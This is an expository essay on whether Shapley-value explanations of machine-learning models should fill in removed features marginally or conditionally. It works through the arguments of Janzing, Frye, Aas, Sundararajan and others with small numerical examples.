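# Whether perturbation-based explanations should be true to the model or true to the data

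## What it means to remove a feature from a model's input

Perturbation-based methods explain a machine-learning model's output by altering its input and recording how the output changes. The input is a list of features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. The output is a number, such as the predicted probability that the applicant will default. To find out how much the debts contributed to that number, an analyst removes them, runs the model again and compares the results. Repeating this for every feature, usually in many combinations, gives each feature a number called its attribution.

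Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about what it means to remove a feature, such as debts, from a model's input. Some hold that an explanation should describe how the trained function responds to its inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur in practice. Others hold that it should describe how the information in the features relates to the output on data that do occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the first kind of explanation true to the model and the second true to the data. The two differ in what the analyst substitutes for the missing feature.

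### Why every removal needs a fill

A trained model is a function with a fixed number of inputs, and it needs a value for each one. The formula f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ can't be evaluated without x₃. Neither can a neural network with a missing input, because its first layer multiplies every input by a weight. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, call the model "undefined on partial input". Entering zero does not remove a feature, because zero is itself a value. Zero debt is a favorable fact about an applicant, and a pixel set to zero is black rather than missing.

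One could avoid the problem by training a separate model for every subset of features, so that each model only needs the features it has. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an older technique for linear models that does this. Ten features already require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models. The resulting numbers also describe all of these models, rather than just the one that made the decision the applicant wants explained.

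So the analyst keeps the same model and replaces the removed feature's value. The replacement can be a single value. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, replaces a patch of an image with the average of neighboring pixels. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares each input with a reference value that the user picks. The analyst can also draw many values from the data, run the model on each, and average the outputs. The dispute is mostly about this second approach, and about which data to draw from.

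### The two value functions

Here x is the record whose prediction needs explaining, X is a record drawn at random from the data, and S is the set of features the analyst keeps. A *value function* v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and it comes in two forms.

Marginal removal fills the removed features from their overall distribution and ignores the kept ones:

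$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{rest})]$$

Conditional removal fills them from their distribution given the kept features:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The formulas look alike, but the difference is easier to see when we apply them to a table of data. In marginal removal, we copy every row, overwrite the columns in S with the values from x, run the model on each altered row and average the outputs. The altered rows may describe things that don't exist. In conditional removal, we keep only the rows that already match x in the columns in S, run the model on them unchanged and average the outputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes this matching procedure in detail. Very few rows may match, since hardly any two people have the same weight to the gram.

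Marginal removal breaks only the dependence between the kept features and the removed ones, a point that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The removed features keep their dependence on one another because each overwritten row retains its own values in all the removed columns.

The two value functions always agree when no feature is known, where both give the model's average output over the data, and when every feature is known, where both give f(x). If the features are independent of one another, the functions also agree for every subset in between, because the distribution of the remaining features given X_S = x_S is the same as their overall distribution, so both formulas compute the same average. The choice between them therefore matters only when the features are dependent, which they nearly always are in real data.

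### From subsets to features

A value function assigns a number to each subset of features, and an explanation needs one for each feature. The usual bridge is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Put the features in a random order and add them one at a time. Each time feature i arrives, record how much v changes. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

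$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, and the fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The attributions always add up to f(x) minus the model's average output. This total is the same under either kind of removal because the two value functions agree when all features are present and when all are removed. How the removed features are filled in affects only how the total is divided among the features.

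The Shapley value is the only way of dividing up a value function v that satisfies certain reasonable axioms, and people often recommend it for that reason. The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't help us choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi say this uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models, because the many value functions in use give very different results. That seems a little strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing a given v, but they are right that it cannot settle this argument.

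Researchers also remove features to evaluate existing explanations. A *deletion score* measures how much a model's output falls when the explanation's highest-ranked features are removed, so it also depends on the values that replace them.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues use a model small enough to work through by hand, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. The output to be explained is f = 6, at the point (1, 1, 1). The features follow a joint normal distribution with zero means and unit variances. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9, and x₁ is independent of both.

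Suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. Under marginal removal, the other features take their overall averages, which are zero, so v = 2 × 1 = 2. Under conditional removal, x₃ takes its average given x₂ = 1, which is 0.9, so v = 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.7. The same calculation gives v for the remaining subsets.

| Known features | v, marginal removal | v, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
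| x₂ | 2 | 4.7 |
| x₃ | 3 | 4.8 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 5.7 |
| x₁, x₃ | 4 | 5.8 |
| x₂, x₃ | 5 | 5 |
| all three | 6 | 6 |

With the marginal v, adding x₁ always raises v by 1, adding x₂ raises it by 2, and adding x₃ raises it by 3, regardless of the order in which they are added. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 2, 3), with no averaging needed.

Under conditional removal, the contributions of x₂ and x₃ depend on which is added first. Adding x₂ before x₃ raises v by 4.7, because x₂ also accounts for most of what x₃ would have contributed. Adding it after x₃ raises v by only 5 − 4.8 = 0.2. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average for x₂ is 2.45. For x₃, the two increases are 4.8 and 5 − 4.7 = 0.3, which average 2.55. The feature x₁ is unrelated to the others, so its value is still 1. The conditional Shapley values are therefore (1, 2.45, 2.55), and both lists sum to 6.

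With a general correlation ρ in place of 0.9, the same arithmetic gives 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. At ρ = 0 the features are independent, and these values equal the marginal ones. As ρ approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, an even split, because two features that always move together carry the same information and conditional removal cannot distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues found in their simulations that credit spread across correlated features in this way.

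If the coefficient of x₂ changes from 2 to 0, the model ignores x₂. Marginal removal then gives x₂ zero attribution, but conditional removal gives it 1.35, half of 3 × 0.9, only because x₂ is correlated with x₃. The conditional result violates what Sundararajan and Najmi call the *dummy axiom*, which requires that a feature that never changes the model's output receive zero attribution. Both calculations are arithmetically correct but answer different questions, so the 1.35 can be called either a mistake about the function or a correct indication that x₂ is informative about the output.

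### Records that cannot exist

Suppose a table lists the heights and weights of a whole population, including infants, and an analyst wants to explain a model's prediction for a man 190 cm tall. To remove his weight marginally, the analyst keeps his height and draws a weight from anyone in the table. Some draws come from infants, so the model must produce an output for a person 190 cm tall who weighs 6 kg. Conditional removal would draw only from the weights of people about as tall as he is.

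Frye and colleagues illustrate the same thing with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They take one digit, keep some of its pixels, and fill in the rest from other images in the collection. The five results they show are patchworks of strokes from different digits, very different from anything in the collection. Making such inputs is called *splicing*.

A spliced record usually lies off the *data manifold*, the region of input space where real data lie. Frye and colleagues make this idea precise by supposing that d hidden quantities, fewer than n, generate the n features. Age, for instance, drives both height and weight through childhood. If there is little noise, real records fill only a d-dimensional surface in the n-dimensional space and must satisfy n − d constraints. Conditional removal evaluates the model only at points that satisfy these constraints, whereas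 splicing generally produces points that violate them, which researchers call *off-manifold inputs*. A closely related term, *out-of-distribution*, describes an input not drawn from the model's training distribution.

Even the three-feature example contains such inputs. With x₂ fixed at 1, marginal removal draws x₃ from its overall distribution, and about 16 percent of the draws fall below −1. In real records with x₂ = 1, x₃ has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.44, so it falls below −1 in roughly one record in 150,000. The linear model remains predictable at such points because it applies the same three coefficients everywhere. A neural network may behave unpredictably there because it had no training data in that region.

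### How the dispute began

The argument goes back to a gap between how SHAP values were defined and how they were computed. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that unified several earlier attribution methods, and an accompanying software package. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, E[f(z) | z_S], which is conditional removal. Exact computation was hard, so they listed two optional assumptions to simplify it. If the features are independent, one can replace the conditional distribution of the missing features with their overall distribution, which is marginal removal. If the model is also linear, one can skip the averaging and insert the mean of each missing feature.

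The paper's practical methods rely on these assumptions. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value reduces to its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. In the example above, this shortcut gives (1, 2, 3), while the definition gives (1, 2.45, 2.55). The correlation of 0.9 violates the independence assumption, but the output includes no warning.

It was even less clear how Tree SHAP, the version of the method for decision trees, removed features. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) repeated that SHAP values use "conditional dependence to measure missingness". Sundararajan and Najmi could not work out what distribution Tree SHAP assumed, so they wrote to Lundberg, who answered that it was the distribution generated by the tree itself. Frye and colleagues later compared Tree SHAP with marginal and conditional removal on survey data about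 drug use with ten yes-or-no features. Its results roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra weight on the most predictive feature. Frye and colleagues' explanation is that trees tend to split on predictive features first, and Tree SHAP gives more weight to features used in early splits. The comparison used one small dataset, but this explanation applies to trees in general.

While researchers all regarded marginal removal as a rough approximation of conditional removal, the obvious next step was to improve the approximation. In 2019, Aas and colleagues proposed methods for estimating the conditional distribution. Janzing and colleagues objected that marginal removal was the right quantity and that defining removal conditionally was the mistake. Their argument treats the model's inputs as causes of its output, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP. Frye and colleagues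 disagreed a year later, arguing that the independence assumption was untenable and proposing new ways to compute the conditional version.

The original framing is still in use. *midr* (2025), a paper on another way of breaking down black-box models, defines SHAP using the conditional expectation, notes that this is hard to estimate from data, and presents Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP as approximations that ease the difficulty. That description omits the view, held by some researchers, that the approximation is the better target.

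### Names, and a warning about citations

Each camp introduced its own terms, and the same two ideas now have at least five pairs of names. In each pair below, the name for marginal removal comes first.

- *Interventional* and *observational*, in Chen and colleagues and much of the later literature. The intervention in question is on the numbers fed to the model and need not correspond to anything one could do to a person.
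- *Off-manifold* and *on-manifold*, in Frye and colleagues.
- *Marginal* (or *unconditional*) *expectation* and *conditional expectation*, in Janzing and colleagues.
- *Random Baseline Shapley* and *Conditional Expectations Shapley*, in Sundararajan and Najmi. Their plain *Baseline Shapley* fills from one chosen record instead of averaging over many.
- *Interventional* and *correlation-dependent*, the settings of SHAP's explainer for linear models as Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes them.

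Some of these words have more than one meaning. Game theorists call the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) a "marginal contribution", which is unrelated to marginal removal and occurs under both kinds of removal. Chen and colleagues use "conditional expectation" for both value functions and distinguish them by the adjective in front.

Citing SHAP does not identify the variant either. Chen and colleagues cite Lundberg and Lee's paper for the observational value function, and Frye and colleagues cite it for the off-manifold one. Both are correct, because the paper's definition uses the observational function and its implementation uses the off-manifold one.

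Other citations are wrong. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), which uses Shapley values to test models for unequal treatment, attributes the interventional approach to Aas, Frye and Zern (each with colleagues), and the observational approach to Sundararajan and Najmi, Datta and colleagues, and Mase and colleagues. The attributions to Zern and Mase are correct, but the other four are reversed. Frye and colleagues argue for on-manifold explanations, starting in their title, and Aas and colleagues set out to estimate conditional distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi do give a procedure for conditional removal, but mainly to show its faults, and they recommend Baseline Shapley instead. Janzing and colleagues cite Datta and colleagues in support of their own marginal view.

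Datta's method may have been labelled conditional for an innocent reason. Sundararajan and Najmi list it among the methods that use conditional expectations, but note that its distribution is the product of the features' separate distributions. Features are independent under such a distribution, so conditioning on some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, and the method is equivalent to marginal removal.

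The same swapped list appears in Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis and in Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which reprints the 2023 paper Ferrara co-wrote. All three repeat one slip, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Only the names are wrong, since Mougan and colleagues give both formulas correctly in an appendix and correctly note that only the interventional variant guarantees zero to a feature that never changes the prediction. When a paper's label and its formula disagree, the formula is the better guide. The removal is conditional if the kept features come after a conditioning bar in the expectation and the distribution is the real one, with its correlations intact.

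## The case for describing the function the model computes

Marginal removal appeals most to people who need to know what a model did with a particular input. Suppose a moving company screens job applicants with a model that receives each applicant's gender and the weight they can lift. Men in the data lift more on average, and the company hires more of them. A rejected woman wants to know whether the model turned her down for her gender or for her lifting ability. The answer matters legally because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

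Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), use the example of a hiring model that takes gender and lifting ability as inputs. They argue that correlations can't show which input the model uses, because hiring is correlated with gender either way. They propose experimenting on the model. Suppose it approves 20 percent of women. The analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random draw from the data, runs the model again, and finds the same approval rate. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability in the same way, women's hiring rises by 20 percent. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, and gender has no influence on its decisions about women.

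This is marginal removal, since the random draw does not depend on the rest of the woman's record. Some of the altered records will describe unusual people, but defenders of the method accept this because the analyst can separate the effects of gender and lifting ability only by breaking the link between them.

### Auditing a model by redrawing its inputs

Datta and colleagues define the influence of input i as the change in some quantity Q when the analyst redraws that input:

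$$\text{influence}(i) = Q(X) - Q(X \text{ with input } i \text{ redrawn})$$

Q can be one person's outcome, a group's approval rate, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. Redrawing one input at a time can miss influence. If a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing just one of those inputs makes no difference to someone young and poor. This happens often in practice. When a model predicted income from census records, more than half of the 19,537 people tested had no single input that influenced their result. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw sets of inputs, drawing each set's values from their joint distribution, and combine the results with the Shapley value.

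They then trained four types of classifier on the census data and on a survey of young Americans, using the survey to predict arrests. They trained each one twice, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender lowered the correlation between gender and the model's output only from 0.218 to 0.215, while the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. For a support vector machine on the arrest data, removing gender raised the correlation from 0.247 to 0.260, while the influence fell from 0.149 to 0.

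The definition guarantees the zeros, so the correlations are the more informative half of the comparison. They barely changed, so an auditor who had only the correlations could not have told which models received gender as an input.

An influence of zero also doesn't show that a model treats men and women alike. The models without gender still produced outputs correlated with it, through other inputs. Datta and colleagues point this out and use the same procedure to look for the inputs responsible. They take Q to be the gap in outcomes between men and women and redraw each input in turn. In one income model, marital status had more influence on the gap than sex did. Marginal removal can therefore expose a proxy for gender, but it attributes the influence to the proxy.

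The method also applies to individuals. One young man in the arrest data, whom Datta and colleagues call Mr. Z, had no history of drug use or smoking, two strong indicators of arrest, but the model still predicted that he would be arrested. His Shapley values showed that race, age and gender mattered most. Because the calculation breaks the correlations between features, they could conclude that the model was using his race directly, rather than a feature correlated with it.

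### Setting an input and observing it

Janzing and colleagues say that this earlier paper contains all of their ideas, at least implicitly. It appeared before SHAP, so it doesn't address the later claim that conditional removal is the proper definition and marginal removal a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues respond to that claim using computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

Pearl distinguishes between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. A low barometer reading is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down won't cause rain. He writes E[Y | X = x] for the average of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, and uses the *do-operator* to write E[Y | do(X = x)] for the average of Y if someone forces X to equal x.

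Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, that all affect Y and share a hidden cause Z. Observing X₁ = x₁ tells us something about Z, and therefore about X₂ and X₃. The average of Y in those cases then reflects the effects of all three variables. To isolate the effect of X₁, we hold it at x₁ and let the others vary as they usually do:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int E[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3$$

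Replacing p(x₂, x₃) with p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) would turn this back into the ordinary conditional average. Nobody has to measure Z, because Z affects Y only through the three variables already in the formula.

Before applying this to a model, we have to decide what we are setting. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the values fed to the algorithm. For example, an applicant's real income normally matches the income field in her record, but a clerk can change the field to 80,000 without changing what she earns.

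The model computes its output as Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ), so the values in its input fields cause the output. Janzing and colleagues admit that this seems trivial, but they stress it because Y is the number the program returns, whereas the thing it predicts, such as a disease, may itself cause the person's features.

Now let T be the set of features the analyst keeps. The intervention do(X_T = x_T) writes the values x_T into those fields, whoever the record belongs to, and the output becomes f(x_T, X_rest). The remaining fields still hold the true features of that person. Editing one field changes neither the person nor the other fields, so X_rest keeps its usual joint distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives

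$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{rest})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

The only causal fact this derivation requires is that the program computes its output from its inputs. It doesn't matter whether age affects income, income affects debt, or some fourth thing affects them all, because those relations hold between the true features, and the intervention takes place after the program has received its copy of them. Most causal questions are much harder, because the investigator can't see the mechanism and must consider hidden common causes. However, the derivation covers only the program, and as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, changing one feature in the real world may change another.

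I don't dispute any step of the derivation, but its conclusion depends on the question being asked. If someone wants to know what happens when particular values enter the model, marginal removal is exactly right even when the features are strongly correlated, and the independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee used to justify it is unnecessary. The derivation doesn't show that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) accepts that intervening is the correct way to fix a feature, but restricts the calculation to the data manifold.

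 That paper gives as its reason that the data don't determine how a model behaves anywhere else.

The argument still had practical effects. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's developers had meanwhile changed its explainer for decision trees in line with the marginal view. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common one. But *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional removal, still warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

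### A feature that copies another

An example from Janzing and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. A model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The record to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The attributions must sum to the difference between this output and the average output, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

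| Known inputs | v, marginal removal | v, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Under conditional removal, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1. Whichever input is added first contributes 1/2 and the other contributes nothing, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4). Under marginal removal, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when x₂ is known. Adding x₁ always contributes 1/2 and adding x₂ contributes nothing, so the attributions are (1/2, 0).

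Janzing and colleagues think this settles the matter, because x₂ has no effect on f. Anyone can check this by changing x₂ and seeing that the output stays the same. However, the check requires an input such as (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, and a model that computed x₂ instead would give the same output as f on every real record. Marginal removal assigns that model (0, 1/2), while conditional removal gives both models the same attributions.

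### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi turn this intuition into a requirement with the dummy axiom. In their formal version, feature i is a dummy if

$$f(x_i, x_{rest}) = f(x_i', x_{rest})$$

for any two values of the feature and every value of the others. Marginal removal always gives such a feature zero attribution, as the axiom requires. If f ignores feature i, then fixing that feature leaves every model output in the average unchanged, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S and each term of the Shapley value is zero.

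The Shapley value's dummy property applies to v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes v. In the copied-feature example, adding x₂ first raises the conditional v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy in v, even though it is one in f. Conditional removal can therefore fail here without violating the theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the conditional v mixes the model with the distribution of the data, so we can no longer learn much about the model from axioms about v.

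They also found the effect in a linear model they trained to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The fitting procedure set seven coefficients to zero, leaving body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal still gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features. This could be a serious problem in a fairness audit, where the explanation might suggest that a company's model relies on a feature the company had excluded as required.

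I think another of their examples is more troubling, because the attribution gets the direction of an effect wrong. The model is f = 100x + y, and the data contain only the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But when x = 1, the conditional Shapley value of y is about +16.1 at y = 0 and −7.9 at y = 1, because y = 0 occurs only alongside x = 1 and so predicts a high output. Marginal removal gives y about −0.67 and +0.33 respectively, which matches its effect in the model.

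Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional removal also violates linearity is weaker. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their separate attributions. In their example, the output to explain comes from the record (5, 5), which is very rare, and nearly all other records are (1, 1) or (1, 2) in equal numbers. The feature y receives 22.5 for the model y², 0 for the model x, and 13.25 for their sum, y² + x. But they explain each separate model using only its own feature. If every explanation includes both features, y receives 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, so linearity holds. The discrepancy arises because conditional removal gives credit to features a model doesn't use.

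Conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues observed this in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the other features' importance, while the marginal method gave it zero.

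The dummy axiom expresses the marginal view precisely but gives little independent reason to adopt it. Its definition of a dummy feature covers every value of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Someone who thinks such combinations are irrelevant needn't agree that x₂ is a dummy in the copied-feature example, because in real records the output changes whenever x₂ does.

Supporters of marginal removal do not accept every axiom about f either. Sundararajan and Najmi also want symmetry, under which two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value should receive equal credit. Take f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (2, 2), where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ equals 2 in 90 percent of records and x₂ in only 10 percent, their attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as a flaw in averaging over the data,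 and prefer to compare the record with a single chosen baseline. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, since the more unusual value moves the output further from its average. Their reply is reasonable, but they are judging the axiom by whether it suits the question being asked, and a supporter of conditional removal can judge the dummy axiom in the same way.

### Testing the two methods on linear models

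Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, because they considered the correct attribution known:

$$\alpha_j\,(x_j - E[X_j])$$

This is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. They measured each method's error as the difference between its Shapley values and this quantity.

The first experiments used simulated Gaussian data. In each of 1,000 runs with three features, they set one coefficient to zero and drew the other two at random, along with the covariances and the record to explain. With ten features, they set three coefficients to zero. Gaussian conditional distributions have an exact formula, so they could sample the removed features directly from the correct conditional distribution.

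Janzing and colleagues used the Human Activity Recognition dataset for a test on real data. It has 10,299 records and 561 features computed from smartphone sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The features are dependent because they all reflect what the person was doing, such as walking or sitting. The conditional distribution was unknown, so they estimated it by giving more weight to records close to the one being explained.

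They report that marginal removal came closer to the correct attributions, and in the Gaussian experiments it was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero. But their standard of correctness is itself the marginal Shapley value. In a linear model, making feature j known always changes the marginal v by αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), whichever features are already known, as in the earlier three-feature example.

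Marginal removal could therefore miss the target only through errors in estimating the means from a sample. A coefficient of zero cancels those errors, which explains why the results were especially precise for features with that coefficient. Conditional removal had a different target. In the earlier example with f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, its exact answer of (1, 2.45, 2.55) would count as an error of 0.45 for x₂ and −0.45 for x₃, even with unlimited data.

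Janzing and colleagues justify their standard on the grounds that f(x) minus its average equals the sum of these terms. But the conditional values add up to the same total, so the total doesn't determine which division is correct. Reading each term as its feature's contribution is natural for anyone interested in the formula, but whether to read the terms that way is the point in dispute. If they had taken the exact conditional Shapley value as the standard, marginal removal would have had the larger errors in the Gaussian experiments.

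The experiments still measure how far apart the two methods can be. The Gaussian results mostly reflect the difference between the definitions, because the conditional distribution was known. The smartphone results combine that difference with errors in estimating the conditional distribution, and the reported histogram does not separate the two. Neither experiment is independent evidence that marginal removal is the right choice, so the case for it depends on the causal argument and on how often people want to know what a model does with its inputs.

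## The case for staying with data that can occur

Suppose a bank's analyst knows how much a customer saves but not what she earns or spends, and has to guess the score the bank's model will give her. People who save a lot tend to earn more, so the analyst would estimate her income from people with similar savings rather than from the whole population. Conditional removal uses the known features in the same way to fill in the missing ones. Its supporters say an explanation should measure how much information each feature gives about the model's output, and that marginal removal discards some of this information.

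In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to be close to the model's output for a record when only the features in S are known. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average output over records that share the known values, which is the conditional value function. They treat marginal removal only as a rough estimate of this quantity. They wrote before Janzing and colleagues made their causal argument, so they do not answer it.

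Frye and colleagues tested how well v(S) predicts a model's full output. They trained a neural network to classify abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. The average squared difference between v(S) and the full output was 0.065 with marginal removal and 0.020 with their best estimate of conditional removal. Supporters of marginal removal can reply that they never meant v(S) as a prediction of the full output.

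Researchers still disagree about whether marginal or conditional Shapley values are the standard version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the marginal view dominant in recent work and notes that the most widely used software follows it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, says conditional values have become standard.

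### Simulations with a conditional answer key

Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data because explanations for real data generally have no ground truth. They drew features from known distributions, trained models on them, and computed exact or nearly exact conditional Shapley values. They measured how far each method's attributions were from those values.

Kernel SHAP, which fills in missing features from their marginal distribution, did worse than every conditional method on a linear model with three Gaussian features once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best conditional method.

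The simulations have the same problem as Janzing and colleagues' experiments, in reverse, because they use conditional values as the correct answer. They show that conditional values can be estimated much better than Kernel SHAP estimates them, but not that conditional values are the right values to estimate.

The choice of method can reverse the sign of an attribution. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. They sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and added up the attributions within each group. For one customer, group 12 raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the conditional method, but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

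Adding up attributions within groups should remove some of the disagreement. In the earlier example f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the correlated features x₂ and x₃ together receive 5 under either method, because they are independent of x₁. The two methods still gave the mortgage groups different totals, so they differed in more than how they divided credit within each group. Correlations between groups, interactions in the model and estimation errors could all contribute. Aas and colleagues trust the conditional result more because of their simulations, but the simulations can't justify that preference.

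### Information and formulas

The bank's model could read a customer's savings directly, or it could calculate them as income minus spending. Suppose savings always equal that difference, and that income and spending are independent. A customer earns 1,000 more than average and spends 1,000 less, so she saves 2,000 more. In thousands, the attributions are:

| Removal and model | Income | Spending | Savings |
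|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model reads savings | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal, model subtracts spending from income | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The conditional attributions are the same for both models because their outputs match for every real customer. Knowing only her income or only her spending raises the expected output by 1. Knowing her savings, or any two of the three features, raises it by 2. Averaging over the possible orders gives the last row.

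Frye and colleagues make the general version of this argument. Savings − income + spending is zero for every real customer, so a programmer can add any multiple of it to the formula without changing any real output. Whenever features satisfy such a constraint, many formulas give the same predictions on real data. Marginal attributions depend on which formula the model uses, while conditional attributions depend only on the information in each feature, which Frye and colleagues think an explanation should describe.

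One reply is that the two formulas are different programs. If a clerk mistypes the savings field, only the first model's output changes, and only the marginal attributions show this difference.

### The optimal-model limit

The information view has an especially simple form when the model is as good as possible. Suppose f(x) equals p(y | x), the true probability of outcome y for someone with features x. The conditional value function then becomes:

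$$v(S) = \sum_{x_{rest}} p(x_{rest} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{rest}) = \sum_{x_{rest}} p(y, x_{rest} \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

Multiplying the two probabilities in the first sum gives the joint probability of the outcome and the unknown features. Summing over every possible value of the unknown features leaves the probability of the outcome given the known ones. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

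A feature therefore receives credit for how much it changes the best available prediction of y. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) extends this result to many other explanation methods. If an analyst scores the predictions by average log loss, v(S) becomes, up to a constant, the *mutual information* between the known features and y, which is how much learning those features reduces uncertainty about y on average.

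Marginal removal doesn't have this property. Frye and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, which they suggest thinking of as disease severity and treatment intensity. Half of the patients are severely ill, and 90 percent of patients receive the treatment that matches their severity. Frye and colleagues set these probabilities of death:

| | Light treatment | Intensive treatment |
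|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Severe illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Among patients who receive intensive treatment, 90 percent are severely ill, so their death rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. This is the conditional v when we know only that a patient received intensive treatment. Marginal removal treats severity as independent of treatment and gives (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and survival, 0.45 is what the death rate would be if doctors gave everyone intensive treatment, not the rate among the patients who receive it now.

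Because real models are not optimal, conditional removal measures the information a feature carries about the model's output, which may differ from the information it carries about the outcome. A feature that predicts death well could still receive almost no credit if the model's predictions were poor enough.

In the limit where f equals p(y | x), the conditional attributions depend only on the data distribution, so a researcher who knew that distribution could calculate them without running the model. They are useful for studying the disease, but much less useful for finding out how one hospital's software works.

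### Retraining the model for every subset

Frye and colleagues tested the optimal-model result on the drug-use survey. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to use people's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had ever taken LSD. The forest was right for 82.2 percent of the people in the test data, compared with about 57 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

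They needed one attribution per feature for the whole model, so they averaged the individual Shapley values over the data. Each value explained the probability that the forest assigned to that person's true answer. The averages, called *global Shapley values*, add up to the model's accuracy minus the part that comes just from how common each answer is. Accuracy here means the chance of being right when one draws each answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities.

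They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used its accuracy as v(S). A feature's Shapley value here is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the inputs. These values agreed with the conditional attributions of the original forest, so conditional removal gave the same information as retraining but required only one forest instead of 1,024. A researcher who wants to shorten the survey could use the conditional attributions to decide which questions to keep.

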